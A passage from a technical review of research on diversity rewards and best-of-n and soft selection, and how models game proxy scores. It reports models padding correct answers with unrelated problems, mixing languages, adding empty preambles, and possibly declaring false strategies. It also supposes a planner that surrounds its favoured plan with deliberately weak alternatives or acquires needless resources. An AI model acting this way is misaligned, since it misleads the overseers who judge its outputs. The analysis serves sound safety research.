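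*π*_ref(*y*) × *p*^(1/*β*),

where *p* is the share of raters who prefer *y*. Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises *p* to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer, and the original model found both equally likely. With *β* = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 among the raters become 4¹⁰ to 1 in the model, or about a million to one. This figure comes from the formula, and a real model won't match it exactly.

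The penalty is the only part of the formula that preserves any variety, so blaming it is a little misleading. Without the penalty, the best model would give the top answer every time. The problem is that one weight controls both how spread out the probabilities are and how close the answers stay to the original model's. Slocum and colleagues give the spread its own weight, *α*, which changes the power from 1/*β* to 1/*α*. In the example, *α* = 0.2 still leaves odds of about 1,000 to 1, and *α* = 1 restores the raters' 4 to 1.

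In their experiments, raising *α* made answers more varied with less loss of quality than the usual method of making each word choice more random, which soon produced nonsense. On hard grade-school mathematics problems, their model did 10% better than the standard one when each had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match the standard model. The standard model did better on easy and medium problems. Quality also fell when *α* was very high. One possible reason is that much of the disagreement among raters is noise, in which case following the majority is an improvement.

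The penalty is probably not the only cause. *Forty Shades of Blue* cites research that identifies biases in the preference data as a cause. It also cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which found that different models give substantially similar answers to open-ended questions. Collecting plans from several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

### Rewarding the volume that answers span

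In September 2025, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, proposed training for quality and diversity together. For each prompt, the model writes *k* answers. A separate program called an embedding model turns each answer into a vector of length 1, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With all the similarities in a table *L*, the diversity of the group is

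Div(*y*₁, …, *yₖ*) = det(*L*).

The determinant is the square of the volume of the box that has the vectors as its edges. For two answers with similarity *s*, it is 1 − *s*², so near-copies span almost no volume. Training then maximizes

(sum of the *k* rewards) + *α* log det(*L*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*_ref),

where *α* is now the weight on diversity. Because the logarithm falls to minus infinity when two answers have the same vector, the program actually uses log det(*L* + *I*), where *I* is the identity matrix.

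Chen and colleagues chose the determinant because average distance, like max-sum selection, favors a few tight clusters that lie far apart. They tested this by asking models 100 times for a city to visit. A model trained only on reward named Tokyo 97 times. A model trained for average distance named New Orleans or Asheville 85 times. A model trained with the determinant named 11 different cities, and its most frequent answer was Budapest, which it named 45 times.

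The determinant has its own weakness, which a made-up case with four answers shows. Suppose that padding an answer with unrelated text gives it a vector halfway between the original answer's and the padding's. (Real embedding models are less tidy.)

| Four answers | Average distance (1 − *s*) | log det(*L* + *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer four times | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two unrelated answers, each given twice | 0.67 | 2.20 |
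| The same answer four times, each with its own unrelated padding | 0.50 | 2.47 |
| Four unrelated answers | 1 | 2.77 |

Padding alone gets about three quarters of the possible gain in the determinant score. It even scores higher than two different answers given twice each, although average distance ranks the two in the opposite order.

### A correct answer followed by another problem

Chen and colleagues ran into this weakness on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. At first they rewarded the model for a correct final answer and added the diversity term. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins, 30 more than she has silver coins, and the task is to find the total. The model correctly answered 110, then went on to a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began solving it.

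The check on the final answer didn't cover anything the model wrote afterwards, so the extra text carried no penalty. In training, each answer gets credit for what it adds to the group's diversity score. With four answers, a fourth copy adds 0.22 and an unrelated fourth answer adds 0.69. The training method also compares answers to the same problem. When all of them are correct, they get the same reward for correctness, and only diversity is left to improve. That probably happened often, since models trained this way get about three quarters of the test problems right.

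The researchers then tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that unrelated text would earn little reward. In a problem about Bobby's lunch and coffee breaks, the model gave the correct total of 5 hours, then invented and solved another problem about how long Bobby has to walk a dog that is on a diet. This padding used Bobby's name from the prompt but was as useless as the earlier padding.

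Chen and colleagues give one example of each trick and don't say how common the tricks were. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so finding the tricks doesn't take much ability.

Adding a paragraph about a dog to a correct answer does the user little harm, but the same trick could be serious in the four-step procedure. If the four padded answers shared an exploit plan, they would still satisfy a dissimilarity rule that allowed a similarity of up to 0.5, and the procedure would carry out the exploit whichever answer it drew at random. A fixed minimum distance removed the parked robot's incentive in the planning example, but it wouldn't help here, because padding can make copies of the same plan different enough to meet the minimum.

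### How far a reward model protects

The padding disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the final-answer check with a reward model that judges the whole response, probably because the reward model could penalize it. The model trained for diversity then solved 76.3% of the problems on a single try, compared with 76.8% for a model trained without the diversity term. With ten tries, it solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9%.

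However, a large enough diversity bonus can outweigh the loss of reward for lower-quality answers during training. The researchers also ran versions with only a tenth of the identity matrix, which makes the difference in diversity score between four copies and four unrelated answers about five times as large. On a test of following instructions, the average score from the reward model fell from 6.56 to 3.44, while the share of four-word sequences that were unique rose from 0.69 to 0.96. Even the score for the best of ten answers fell from 8.74 to 6.38.

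A reward model is also a proxy, with errors of its own. The one in *Forty Shades of Blue* tends to favor long answers. When the researchers trained GLM-4-9B with it, the model began its answers with empty phrases such as "As a model...". This padding exploited the reward model's quality score, which was supposed to prevent padding. On NoveltyBench, a separate test of varied answers, the model's quality score was 4.14 before the training and 2.739 after it. Deleting the preambles raised the score to 3.302, which the paper describes as a recovery, though it remained below the original score.

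This kind of error would be hard to spot in Chen and colleagues' results outside mathematics, where they measure quality with a reward score, because padding that raised that score would count as an improvement. In mathematics, their remedy replaces a check of the final answer that is nearly impossible to fool with a judgment that covers more but is easier to fool. They acknowledge that needing a reward model limits the method on reasoning tasks.

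### Paying only for correct answers

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* adds a capped diversity bonus to a reward based on a final-answer check. Only correct answers can earn the bonus, and its weight falls during training. It depends either on how much an answer's wording differs from that of the other answers or on the share of its formulas that appear in no other answer.

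The paper compares four rules for which answers get the diversity bonus. When all answers or only wrong ones got it, the answers became extremely long and test accuracy fell badly. Adding a length penalty to the rule that rewarded all answers stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the best version averaged 43.1%, compared with 40.7% for similar training without the bonus.

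This defense shouldn't stop the trick with Gretchen's coins, because that answer was correct. Suppose all four formulas in an answer also appear in other answers, so its formula bonus is zero. If the model adds an unrelated problem with six new formulas, six of the ten are unique and the bonus rises to 0.6, while the final answer still passes the check. There is no sign that this happened often. Another language model ranked answers from several methods on qualities including relevance and efficiency, and it put this method's first in 76.4% of cases. The cap and the falling weight may have kept the incentive to add unrelated problems small, but the comparison of the four rules doesn't test either of them.

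The paper also claims to prove that the bonus can't change which policy is best, whatever its weight, but this can't be right for finished answers. By the paper's own algebra, the bonuses along the way add up to the diversity of the complete answer, apart from a discount. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and diversity runs from 0 to 1, a weight of 2 would make a highly unusual wrong answer score higher than an ordinary correct one. The protection therefore comes from the rule about correct answers rather than from the proof.

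### A quality gate with penalties

Open-ended questions have no correct answer to check, so *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a quality gate instead. The model answers each prompt in six numbered roles ("You are role 1", and so on), and each answer earns

*λ*_q × (quality) + *λ*_d × *g* × *d* + (penalties for length, language and format).

The gate *g* is 1 if the reward model's score for the answer reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The diversity term *d* is the distance from the answer to the most similar of the other five. An answer identical to another therefore earns nothing, even if a third answer is far from both.

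To set the threshold for a prompt, the program scores five answers from the original model. It starts from the worst score and adds a fraction of the gap between the average and best scores. The threshold therefore adapts to the difficulty of the prompt, but if the fraction is small, an answer barely better than the worst of the five will pass.

On seven tests of general ability, the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 73.2%, up from 62.9%. On open-ended prompts, its Vendi score, an estimate of how many really different answers a set contains, rose from 1.8 to 4.4. The researchers also tried versions without the gate:

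- With a reward for diversity alone, the answers were the most varied of all, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in roles.
- With a weighted sum of quality and diversity, a diversity weight of 1 added only a little variety. Weights of 10 and 100 added much more, at the cost of accuracy in roles.

The penalties were still needed with the gate. Without the language penalty, some models raised their diversity by mixing languages, and quality dropped. Even with both the gate and the penalties, quality sometimes fell. For a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers, the average distance between answers on NoveltyBench rose from 0.26 to 0.80, while their quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

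### Checking that a declared strategy is real

In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward differences in method instead of text. Their model writes programs for problems such as planning delivery routes. Before writing each program, it names one of three strategies: passing the problem to a general-purpose solver, writing an exact algorithm for it, or using heuristic search, which improves a rough solution step by step.

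Each correct program earns a bonus of −log *p* / log *N*, where *N* is the number of correct programs and *p* is the share of them that use the same strategy. Suppose 16 programs are correct, 15 of them use a solver, and one uses heuristic search. Each solver program earns 0.02, and the heuristic search program earns 1. A model could collect most of that bonus by writing the same solver program and calling it heuristic search.

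To prevent this, the training software checks each program for evidence of its declared strategy. A program declared as a solver program must call a solver, while one declared as heuristic must not call a solver and must contain a sign of heuristic search, such as the term "simulated annealing". A program that fails the check gets no diversity bonus and is left out when the software calculates how common each strategy is.

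Zhang and colleagues say a model could in principle give false labels, but they don't report seeing this. Their check should catch the crudest cases. But the check also counts signs of heuristic search in the explanation that accompanies the code, so a program that tries every possible route might still pass as heuristic search if its explanation used the right words.

They add a smaller bonus for unusual running times within a strategy, which a model could earn by making some programs slow on purpose. They found no sign that models did this. On the six benchmarks with short problems, 90% of the correct programs finished within about 0.2 seconds, and on the industrial problems the slowest programs were faster than before training. These results rule out long delays, but short ones could still earn the bonus because the method groups running times by their ratios. For example, an extra hundredth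 of a second could move a program that takes two hundredths into a different group.

The bonuses did improve results on four benchmarks. A model trained without them solved 42.6% of problems on one try and 58.5% within eight tries, while one trained with both bonuses solved 45.6% and 62.3%. Both were trained with the label check in place, so this comparison doesn't show how much the check matters.

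### Four ways to look diverse

The tricks in these studies fall into four kinds:

| Kind | How it raises the diversity score | Evidence | Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface variation | Changes the language, wording or format and keeps the substance | *Forty Shades of Blue* documents language mixing | Penalties for language and format |
| Filler | Adds text that has nothing to do with the task | Chen and colleagues document it twice | A judge that reads the whole answer |
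| False labels | Declares a rare strategy and uses a common one | Inferred; Zhang and colleagues only guard against it | Comparing the label with the code |
| Weak alternatives | Surrounds one serious option with poor ones | Lower average quality is documented; doing it to steer the choice is inferred | A quality threshold for every option |

With weak alternatives, unlike the other kinds, the options really are different. In its six roles, the trained Qwen3-8B answered the question about a well-received book with six different books. Four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. *The Night Fire* is a crime novel by a popular author, but it does not regularly appear on lists of top books. Someone who wanted a classic would be choosing between only two of the six, *To Kill a Mockingbird* and *The Great Gatsby*.

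The mathematics results show that weak alternatives make a random draw more likely to fail. With a strong diversity term, the model of Chen and colleagues solved 63.5% of problems on one try and 91.3% within ten. With a gentler term, the figures were 76.7% and 92.7%. A random draw would therefore fail about 1.6 times as often with the strong term, although the chance that the ten include a correct answer barely changed. In another pair of runs, stronger pressure for diversity raised the ten-try figure from 91.2% to 93.9% but lowered the one-try figure from 76.3% to 73.3%.

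These models could have done this without intending to. A planner that wanted its favorite plan to win could produce the same pattern deliberately by making every other plan on the shortlist obviously bad. That would work if a person picks the best plan. It would work less well with an equal random draw, which gives the favorite only a 1/*k* chance, but the draw would then usually select a bad plan to be carried out.

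A planner may also offer weak alternatives because it is bad at them. The small model that Zhang and colleagues started from solved 50.7% of problems on one try when prompted to use a solver, but only 43.3% when allowed to choose among the three strategies. After training with the diversity bonuses, the model with three strategies solved 62.0%, slightly more than the 60.4% for a model trained to use only a solver.

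## Drawing several answers or actions and selecting among them

Instead of training a model to give varied answers, a developer can draw several answers from the unchanged model and use the proxy score to pick one. The usual method, best-of-*n*, keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. A softer version picks one of the *n* answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. The two methods differ only in how they make the final choice, so comparing them shows whether some randomness at that step protects true value.

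### Why best-of-*n* amplifies a plan at most *n* times

Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* in a single draw. Let *F*(*a*) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than *a*, and *F*⁻(*a*) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Suppose no two answers have the same score, so that *F*(*a*) − *F*⁻(*a*) = *γ*(*a*). Best-of-*n* returns *a* when none of the *n* draws scores higher than *a* and at least one of them is *a*. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show, this happens with probability

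*P*(*a*) = *F*(*a*)ⁿ − *F*⁻(*a*)ⁿ.

The difference between two *n*th powers factors as

*x*ⁿ − *y*ⁿ = (*x* − *y*)(*x*ⁿ⁻¹ + *x*ⁿ⁻²*y* + … + *y*ⁿ⁻¹).

Here *x* − *y* is *γ*(*a*), and the second bracket has *n* terms, each at most 1. So *P*(*a*) ≤ *nγ*(*a*), and the amplification is at most *n*. This is the earlier *n*/*q* limit with *q* = 1. The amplification of a rare answer with the top score is very close to *n*.

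Researchers more often measure how far best-of-*n* moves from the original model by the KL divergence, the average of ln(*P*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*)) over the answers that best-of-*n* returns. Many papers give its value as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, about 1.4 for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large *n* is.

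Low divergence protects less well than low amplification. Suppose another procedure raised the chance of an exploit from one in a million to one in a hundred and left the relative chances of all other answers unchanged. Its divergence would be about 0.08, less than the limit of 0.19 for best-of-2. But it would make the exploit 10,000 times more likely, while best-of-2 can at most double its chance.

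The cap of *n* stops being reassuring when *n* is large. Suppose 1% of a model's plans are good, one in 10,000 is an exploit with an even higher score, and the rest are useless:

| Draws | Chance of a good plan | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

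The chance of a good plan peaks at about 460 draws, but that is the best *n* only if an exploit is no worse than a useless plan. If an exploit does ten times as much harm as a good plan does good, the best *n* drops to about 220. As with the choice of *q*, we can't find either number from the proxy score alone.

### How often true value can change direction

In the table, true value rises and then falls. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this is one of only four patterns expected true value can follow as *n* grows in best-of-*n*. It can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. If they are right, a developer could find the best *n* by looking for a single turning point.

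They state this for any true value that has upper and lower limits, which is too general. Suppose the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles by proxy score are good, the answers from there up to the top 0.1% are exploits, and the top 0.1% are excellent solutions that really deserve their scores. Everything below the median is useless. The chance of getting a good or excellent answer is then

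0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

True value rises to 61% at three draws, falls to 5% at about 45, and climbs back to 63% at 1,000.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing condition. As *n* grows, expected true value under best-of-*n* can't change direction more often than the curve of average true value against proxy-score percentile does. The four patterns therefore cover every case in which that curve changes direction at most once, as it does in the table's example. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a score that overstates every answer by the same amount does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also points out.

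Their result also limits what can be learned from a test. Best-of-*n* depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/*n* of the curve. A flaw that affects only the top ten-thousandth of answers can change the average result by at most 0.3% of the possible range at *n* = 32, but it can dominate at *n* = 100,000. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a curve still rising at the largest number of answers tested will keep rising beyond it.

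### Heavy-tailed errors and what followed

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) gave an early warning about large *n* in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They simulated best-of-*n* with up to 65,536 draws, adding a random error to each plan's true value to get its proxy score. In most runs the true values varied twice as much as the errors, so the score was fairly good in ordinary use. When the errors followed a bell curve, true value kept rising with *n*. When the errors were heavy-tailed, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, true value started to fall after a few hundred or a few thousand draws in five of the six combinations tested, and peaked much later in the sixth. With an even more extreme type of error, selection never improved true value.

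The reason is that a very high score needs an explanation, and with heavy tails the likeliest one is a single huge error.

Kwa and colleagues also proved a result like El-Mhamdi and Hoang's for an agent that, much as the four-step procedure does, picks at random among all plans that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the chosen plan's expected true value back to that of an ordinary draw, since nearly all plans above a very high threshold score that high because of error.

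When Kwa and colleagues looked at two real reward models, the scores seemed to have light tails. But other researchers had already seen true quality fall when such models were heavily optimized, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that the errors depended on the quality of the answer. Gui and colleagues show how true quality can fall even with bell-shaped errors. If bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, the highest scores will belong to bad answers once enough answers are drawn, and best-of-*n* will do worse than a random pick. In one of their simulations where true value fell, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

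Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for where the trouble starts. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers both follow bell curves, with means *μ*_c and *μ*_w and standard deviations *σ*_c and *σ*_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

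*n* = exp[(*μ*_c − *μ*_w)² / (2(*σ*_w − *σ*_c)²)].

If the means are 1 apart and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, this is about 7 draws when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 3,000 when they have one of 1.25. A small mistake in measuring the spread could therefore make a planned *n* hundreds of times too large.

Yano and colleagues propose estimating these numbers without knowing which answers are right. They fit two bell curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. This seems risky if exploits are common enough to form a high-scoring group, since the method would treat that group as the right answers.

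Gui and colleagues tested how common the problem is with real reward models, using 13 of them on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct more often than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two draws and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at 32 draws. A few dozen draws therefore did no harm on most tasks, but the exceptions matter for coding agents, which would use the method for programming.

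### Soft selection, and tuning its strength

Soft selection draws *n* answers with proxy scores *r*₁, …, *rₙ* and picks answer *i* with probability

*e*^(*λrᵢ*) / (*e*^(*λr*₁) + … + *e*^(*λrₙ*)).

If *λ* is 0, all *n* answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is equivalent to drawing a single answer from the model. As *λ* grows, the method approaches best-of-*n*. Unlike best-of-*n*, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying *λ* by ten.

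It also has a cap on amplification that doesn't grow with *n*. If scores run from 0 to 1, each of the other answers has a weight of at least 1, so no answer's chance of selection can exceed *e*^*λ* / (*e*^*λ* + *n* − 1). A plan could turn up in any of the *n* draws, so its amplification is at most

*n* × *e*^*λ* / (*e*^*λ* + *n* − 1),

which is never more than *e*^*λ*. With *λ* = 2, nothing becomes more than about 7.4 times as likely, even with a million draws.

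To see what the randomness can do, take the earlier example with 10,000 draws, and suppose useless plans score 0, good plans 0.9 and the exploit 1:

| *λ* | Chance of a good plan | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 58% | 42% |
| Best-of-*n* | 37% | 63% |

Soft selection works well here because the exploit scores only slightly higher than the good plans, which are a hundred times as common. If good plans scored 0.5, the chance of selecting the exploit at *λ* = 10 would be about 35%.

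Khalaf and colleagues also propose a variant called best-of-Poisson, which replaces the fixed number of draws with a random one. The program picks a number from a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, adds 1, draws that many answers and keeps the best. Amplification is at most *μ* + 1, the average number of draws. The method needs only one setting instead of two. If proxy scores are spread evenly, it nearly matches the mathematically ideal trade-off between score and KL divergence, with a difference in divergence of at most 0.007. But this ideal is defined by the proxy score, so too large a *μ* reduces true value just as too large an *n* does.

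HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing the setting, requires a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true values. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, then finds the setting at which a small increase in selection strength no longer changes expected true value. For soft selection, this is where true value and proxy percentile stop being correlated, on average, within the weighted set of draws.

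In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, true value is highest at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy score. On a scale where the best possible answer has a true value of 1, a single draw averages 0.19. The selected answer's average peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws and falls to 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune finds the peak exactly. But Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of a single turning point doesn't cover soft selection, so the best *λ* is harder to find there.

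The need for true values is the bigger limitation. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model or a more expensive reward model as the judge, but that judge is another proxy. An exploit that gets a high score from both proxies would look like a good answer during tuning, and an exploit too rare to appear in the sample would not affect the chosen setting.

The researchers ran two sets of experiments on language models. In the first, a small model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and the researchers deliberately reversed the proxy score's ranking at the top of the range. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft selection with the best *λ* beat best-of-*n* from around 50 draws onward, by about 10% in the chance of getting a summary at least 10% better than a random one.

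The second set of experiments used proxies that went wrong without deliberate tampering. The researchers trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for true value, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. They selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true value rose and then fell under best-of-*n*, but with a well-chosen *λ* it reached the peak without the later drop. In others, the proxy disagreed with the larger model from the start, and ignoring the score completely worked best.

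For a user with labeled examples, capping the number of draws may work just as well as choosing randomly among them. Across their 65 combinations, Gui and colleagues found that choosing a cap from test data improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using 32 draws, while a soft random rule based on ranks improved it by 0.68. On the six bad combinations, both improved it by about 9 points.

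### A robot that chooses among sampled actions

Most of this work concerns single answers, but a planner that acts must choose repeatedly. In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested selection on a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The arm's controller, *π*₀.₅, is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, the robot carried out the chosen one for five time steps, and the process repeated for up to 200 steps.

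The 60 test cases came from 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each case. The robot had to grasp objects correctly, hand things to people, and move objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint.

A second simulator, the verifier, predicted what each proposed movement would do over the next five steps. Its score gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The researchers then put one of three errors into the verifier while leaving the robot's own world unchanged:

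- random errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects,
- a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands,
- a simulated arm that responded too strongly.

With an accurate verifier, increasing the number of candidates from one to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty verifiers, these figures averaged 47.0% and 9.1%. Selecting with them still helped slightly on average, but lost about half of the gain in safe completions and most of the reduction in violations.

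In some groups of tasks, more candidates made results worse. On the hardest tasks involving people, with a verifier that made the arm too responsive, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered safe completions from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. With more runs per case, safe completions fell from 77% to 64% and violations rose from 13% to 20%. In a banana-placing task, the robot always finished, but violations rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and the banana figures come from only ten runs each, so the examples are better evidence that more candidates can make results worse than of how often this happens.

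In the frying-pan task, as the number of candidates increased from five to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, but their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, but its success rate reached 100% with an accurate verifier.

The problem persisted when the researchers added a safety filter that rejected every movement the verifier predicted would break a constraint. They applied it to decisions saved from runs with position errors, and the filtered choice was still unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. Part of this increase may arise because the five-candidate count leaves out 268 decisions in which no movement passed the filter, and these may have been the most dangerous. But missed violations also roughly tripled under the two errors in the arm's response, where the number of decisions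 counted hardly changed.

Khattar and colleagues then kept 75 candidates and tried soft selection at four strengths. They called the strength *β* and first divided the scores by their typical spread among candidates. The table shows the setting they highlighted for each error:

| Verifier | Choice | Safe completions | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single draw | 43.8% | 10.3% |
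| Accurate | Best of 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position errors | Best of 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Position errors | Soft, *β* = 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | Best of 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too weak | Soft, *β* = 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | Best of 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Arm too strong | Soft, *β* = 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Moderately soft selection helped under both kinds of error in the arm's response, and helped slightly under position errors. Very soft selection, with *β* = 0.5, lost most of the improvement over a single draw. This fits the calculated example above, where selection with a small *λ* rarely picked the exploit but also rarely picked a good plan.

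These gains are promising but uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a safe-completion rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The gains of 4 or 5 points are therefore only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference. Picking the best of four strengths after seeing the results also exaggerates the benefit, another example of the optimizer's curse. No single strength was best on both measures for every error.

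"Moderate" is also relative. At *β* = 16, a movement whose score is one typical spread higher than another's is about nine million times as likely to be chosen, so the draw is random only among movements with almost the same score. Drawing from a shortlist with equal probability favors high scores much less, unless the threshold for the shortlist is very high.

On the hardest tasks involving people, changing the weights on safety and progress and using soft selection raised safe completions at 75 candidates from 34 to 43 out of 50 runs. Changing the weights didn't work in general. When the verifier's arm was too weak, safe completions fell from 54.2% to 48.8%. Under position errors, the fitting procedure gave safety zero weight, and violations rose.

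Repeated choice makes any guarantee much weaker. The robot makes up to 40 decisions in a run, and each can multiply a movement's probability by up to 75, so the cap for a whole sequence is 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. This cap is too large to usefully limit harms that arise from a combination of steps, and quantilizing each step separately has the same problem.

### Penalizing unfamiliar candidates

Another way to avoid false high scores is to distrust answers that look unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, pick the answer with the highest value of

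(proxy score) − *λ* × (unfamiliarity),

where *λ* is now the strength of the penalty. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict what happens inside the reward model when it reads ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those in its training data, and its squared error becomes the penalty. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this kind of error as a bonus, to make agents explore new situations. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty.

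They drew up to 512 answers per question from a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the network only on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Test | Proxy score only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
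| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder tests, ignoring the proxy score and picking the most familiar answer worked best, which is a poor result for the reward model. Similarly, in Carey's tests of quantilizers, plain imitation did better than using the score in two of three tasks.

Some of the improvement may come from the format of the answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong calculation that ignored the requested format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format moved from 976th to first. Penalizing unfamiliar answers helps when ordinary answers are mostly sound and exploits look strange. It can't catch a mistake the model makes routinely,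 and it also lowers the score of an excellent but unusual answer.

This penalty and a dissimilarity rule have nearly opposite effects. A rule that picks the candidates farthest apart tends to shortlist outliers, which the penalty is meant to keep from being selected. The two can still work together, because the rule measures distance between candidates, while the penalty measures distance from ordinary answers. A planner could reject unfamiliar plans first and then look for variety among the rest. If the penalty were applied only after the shortlist was complete, there might be only outliers left to choose from.

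### Adding a dissimilarity rule before the draw

None of these experiments requires the candidates to differ. The draws vary only through the model's own randomness and can be nearly identical. The results support making the final choice somewhat random, as in step 4 of the procedure, but they don't show what requiring the candidates to differ, as in step 3, would add.

The calculated example suggests that requiring dissimilar plans could make choosing an exploit more likely. With 10,000 draws, an equal choice among all the plans that score at least 0.9 picks an exploit about 1% of the time. If the dissimilarity rule keeps only one good plan and one exploit, the chance rises to about 32%. That is still half the figure for best-of-*n*, so comparing the full procedure only with best-of-*n* would make it look like a success.

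In the robot study, the effect of removing near-copies would probably depend on the type of error. If the verifier makes a separate random position error for each candidate, two almost identical movements can get very different scores. Removing near-copies wouldn't target these errors, because the copies don't share them, and it could even discard the accurately scored version of a movement and keep the overrated one. If the simulated arm responds too strongly, similar movements get similar errors. Many versions of one misjudged movement might then fill the top places, and limiting them to one place on the shortlist could help.

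Khattar and colleagues already have data that could start to answer the question. For the runs with position errors, they recorded both the faulty and the accurate score of all 75 candidates at each decision. A researcher could set a threshold on the faulty score, then compare random draws from all the movements that pass with draws from a shortlist of dissimilar ones, using the average accurate score. Testing the errors in the arm's response would require replaying the unchosen movements in the accurate simulator.

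A good result for single decisions might not carry over to whole tasks. Suppose one shortlisted movement passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right. A robot that samples again every five steps could start one way, switch to the other and hit the obstacle. The procedure would have to choose between complete routes or make the robot keep to its first choice until it passes the obstacle.

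## Dangers that most acceptable plans may share

Suppose an agent has to finish a data analysis by morning. One rented computer is enough, but nine out of ten acceptable plans involve renting a dozen. The plans can differ in software, suppliers and the order of steps, so they easily satisfy a dissimilarity rule based on these. However long the shortlist is, a plan drawn at random will still involve acquiring needless resources 90% of the time.

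If the planner writes five plans independently, at least one of them is modest with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 29 plans, the probability passes 95%. This helps only if something recognizes the modest plan and chooses it. Suppose a reviewer rejects nine in ten of the greedy plans, never rejects a modest one, and picks at random from the remaining plans. With five plans, the reviewer gets a modest plan 34% of the time, a greedy one 31% of the time and no plan 35% of the time. Five plans from one planner are also unlikely to be independent. If the planner tends to rent a dozen computers, all five plans may do so.

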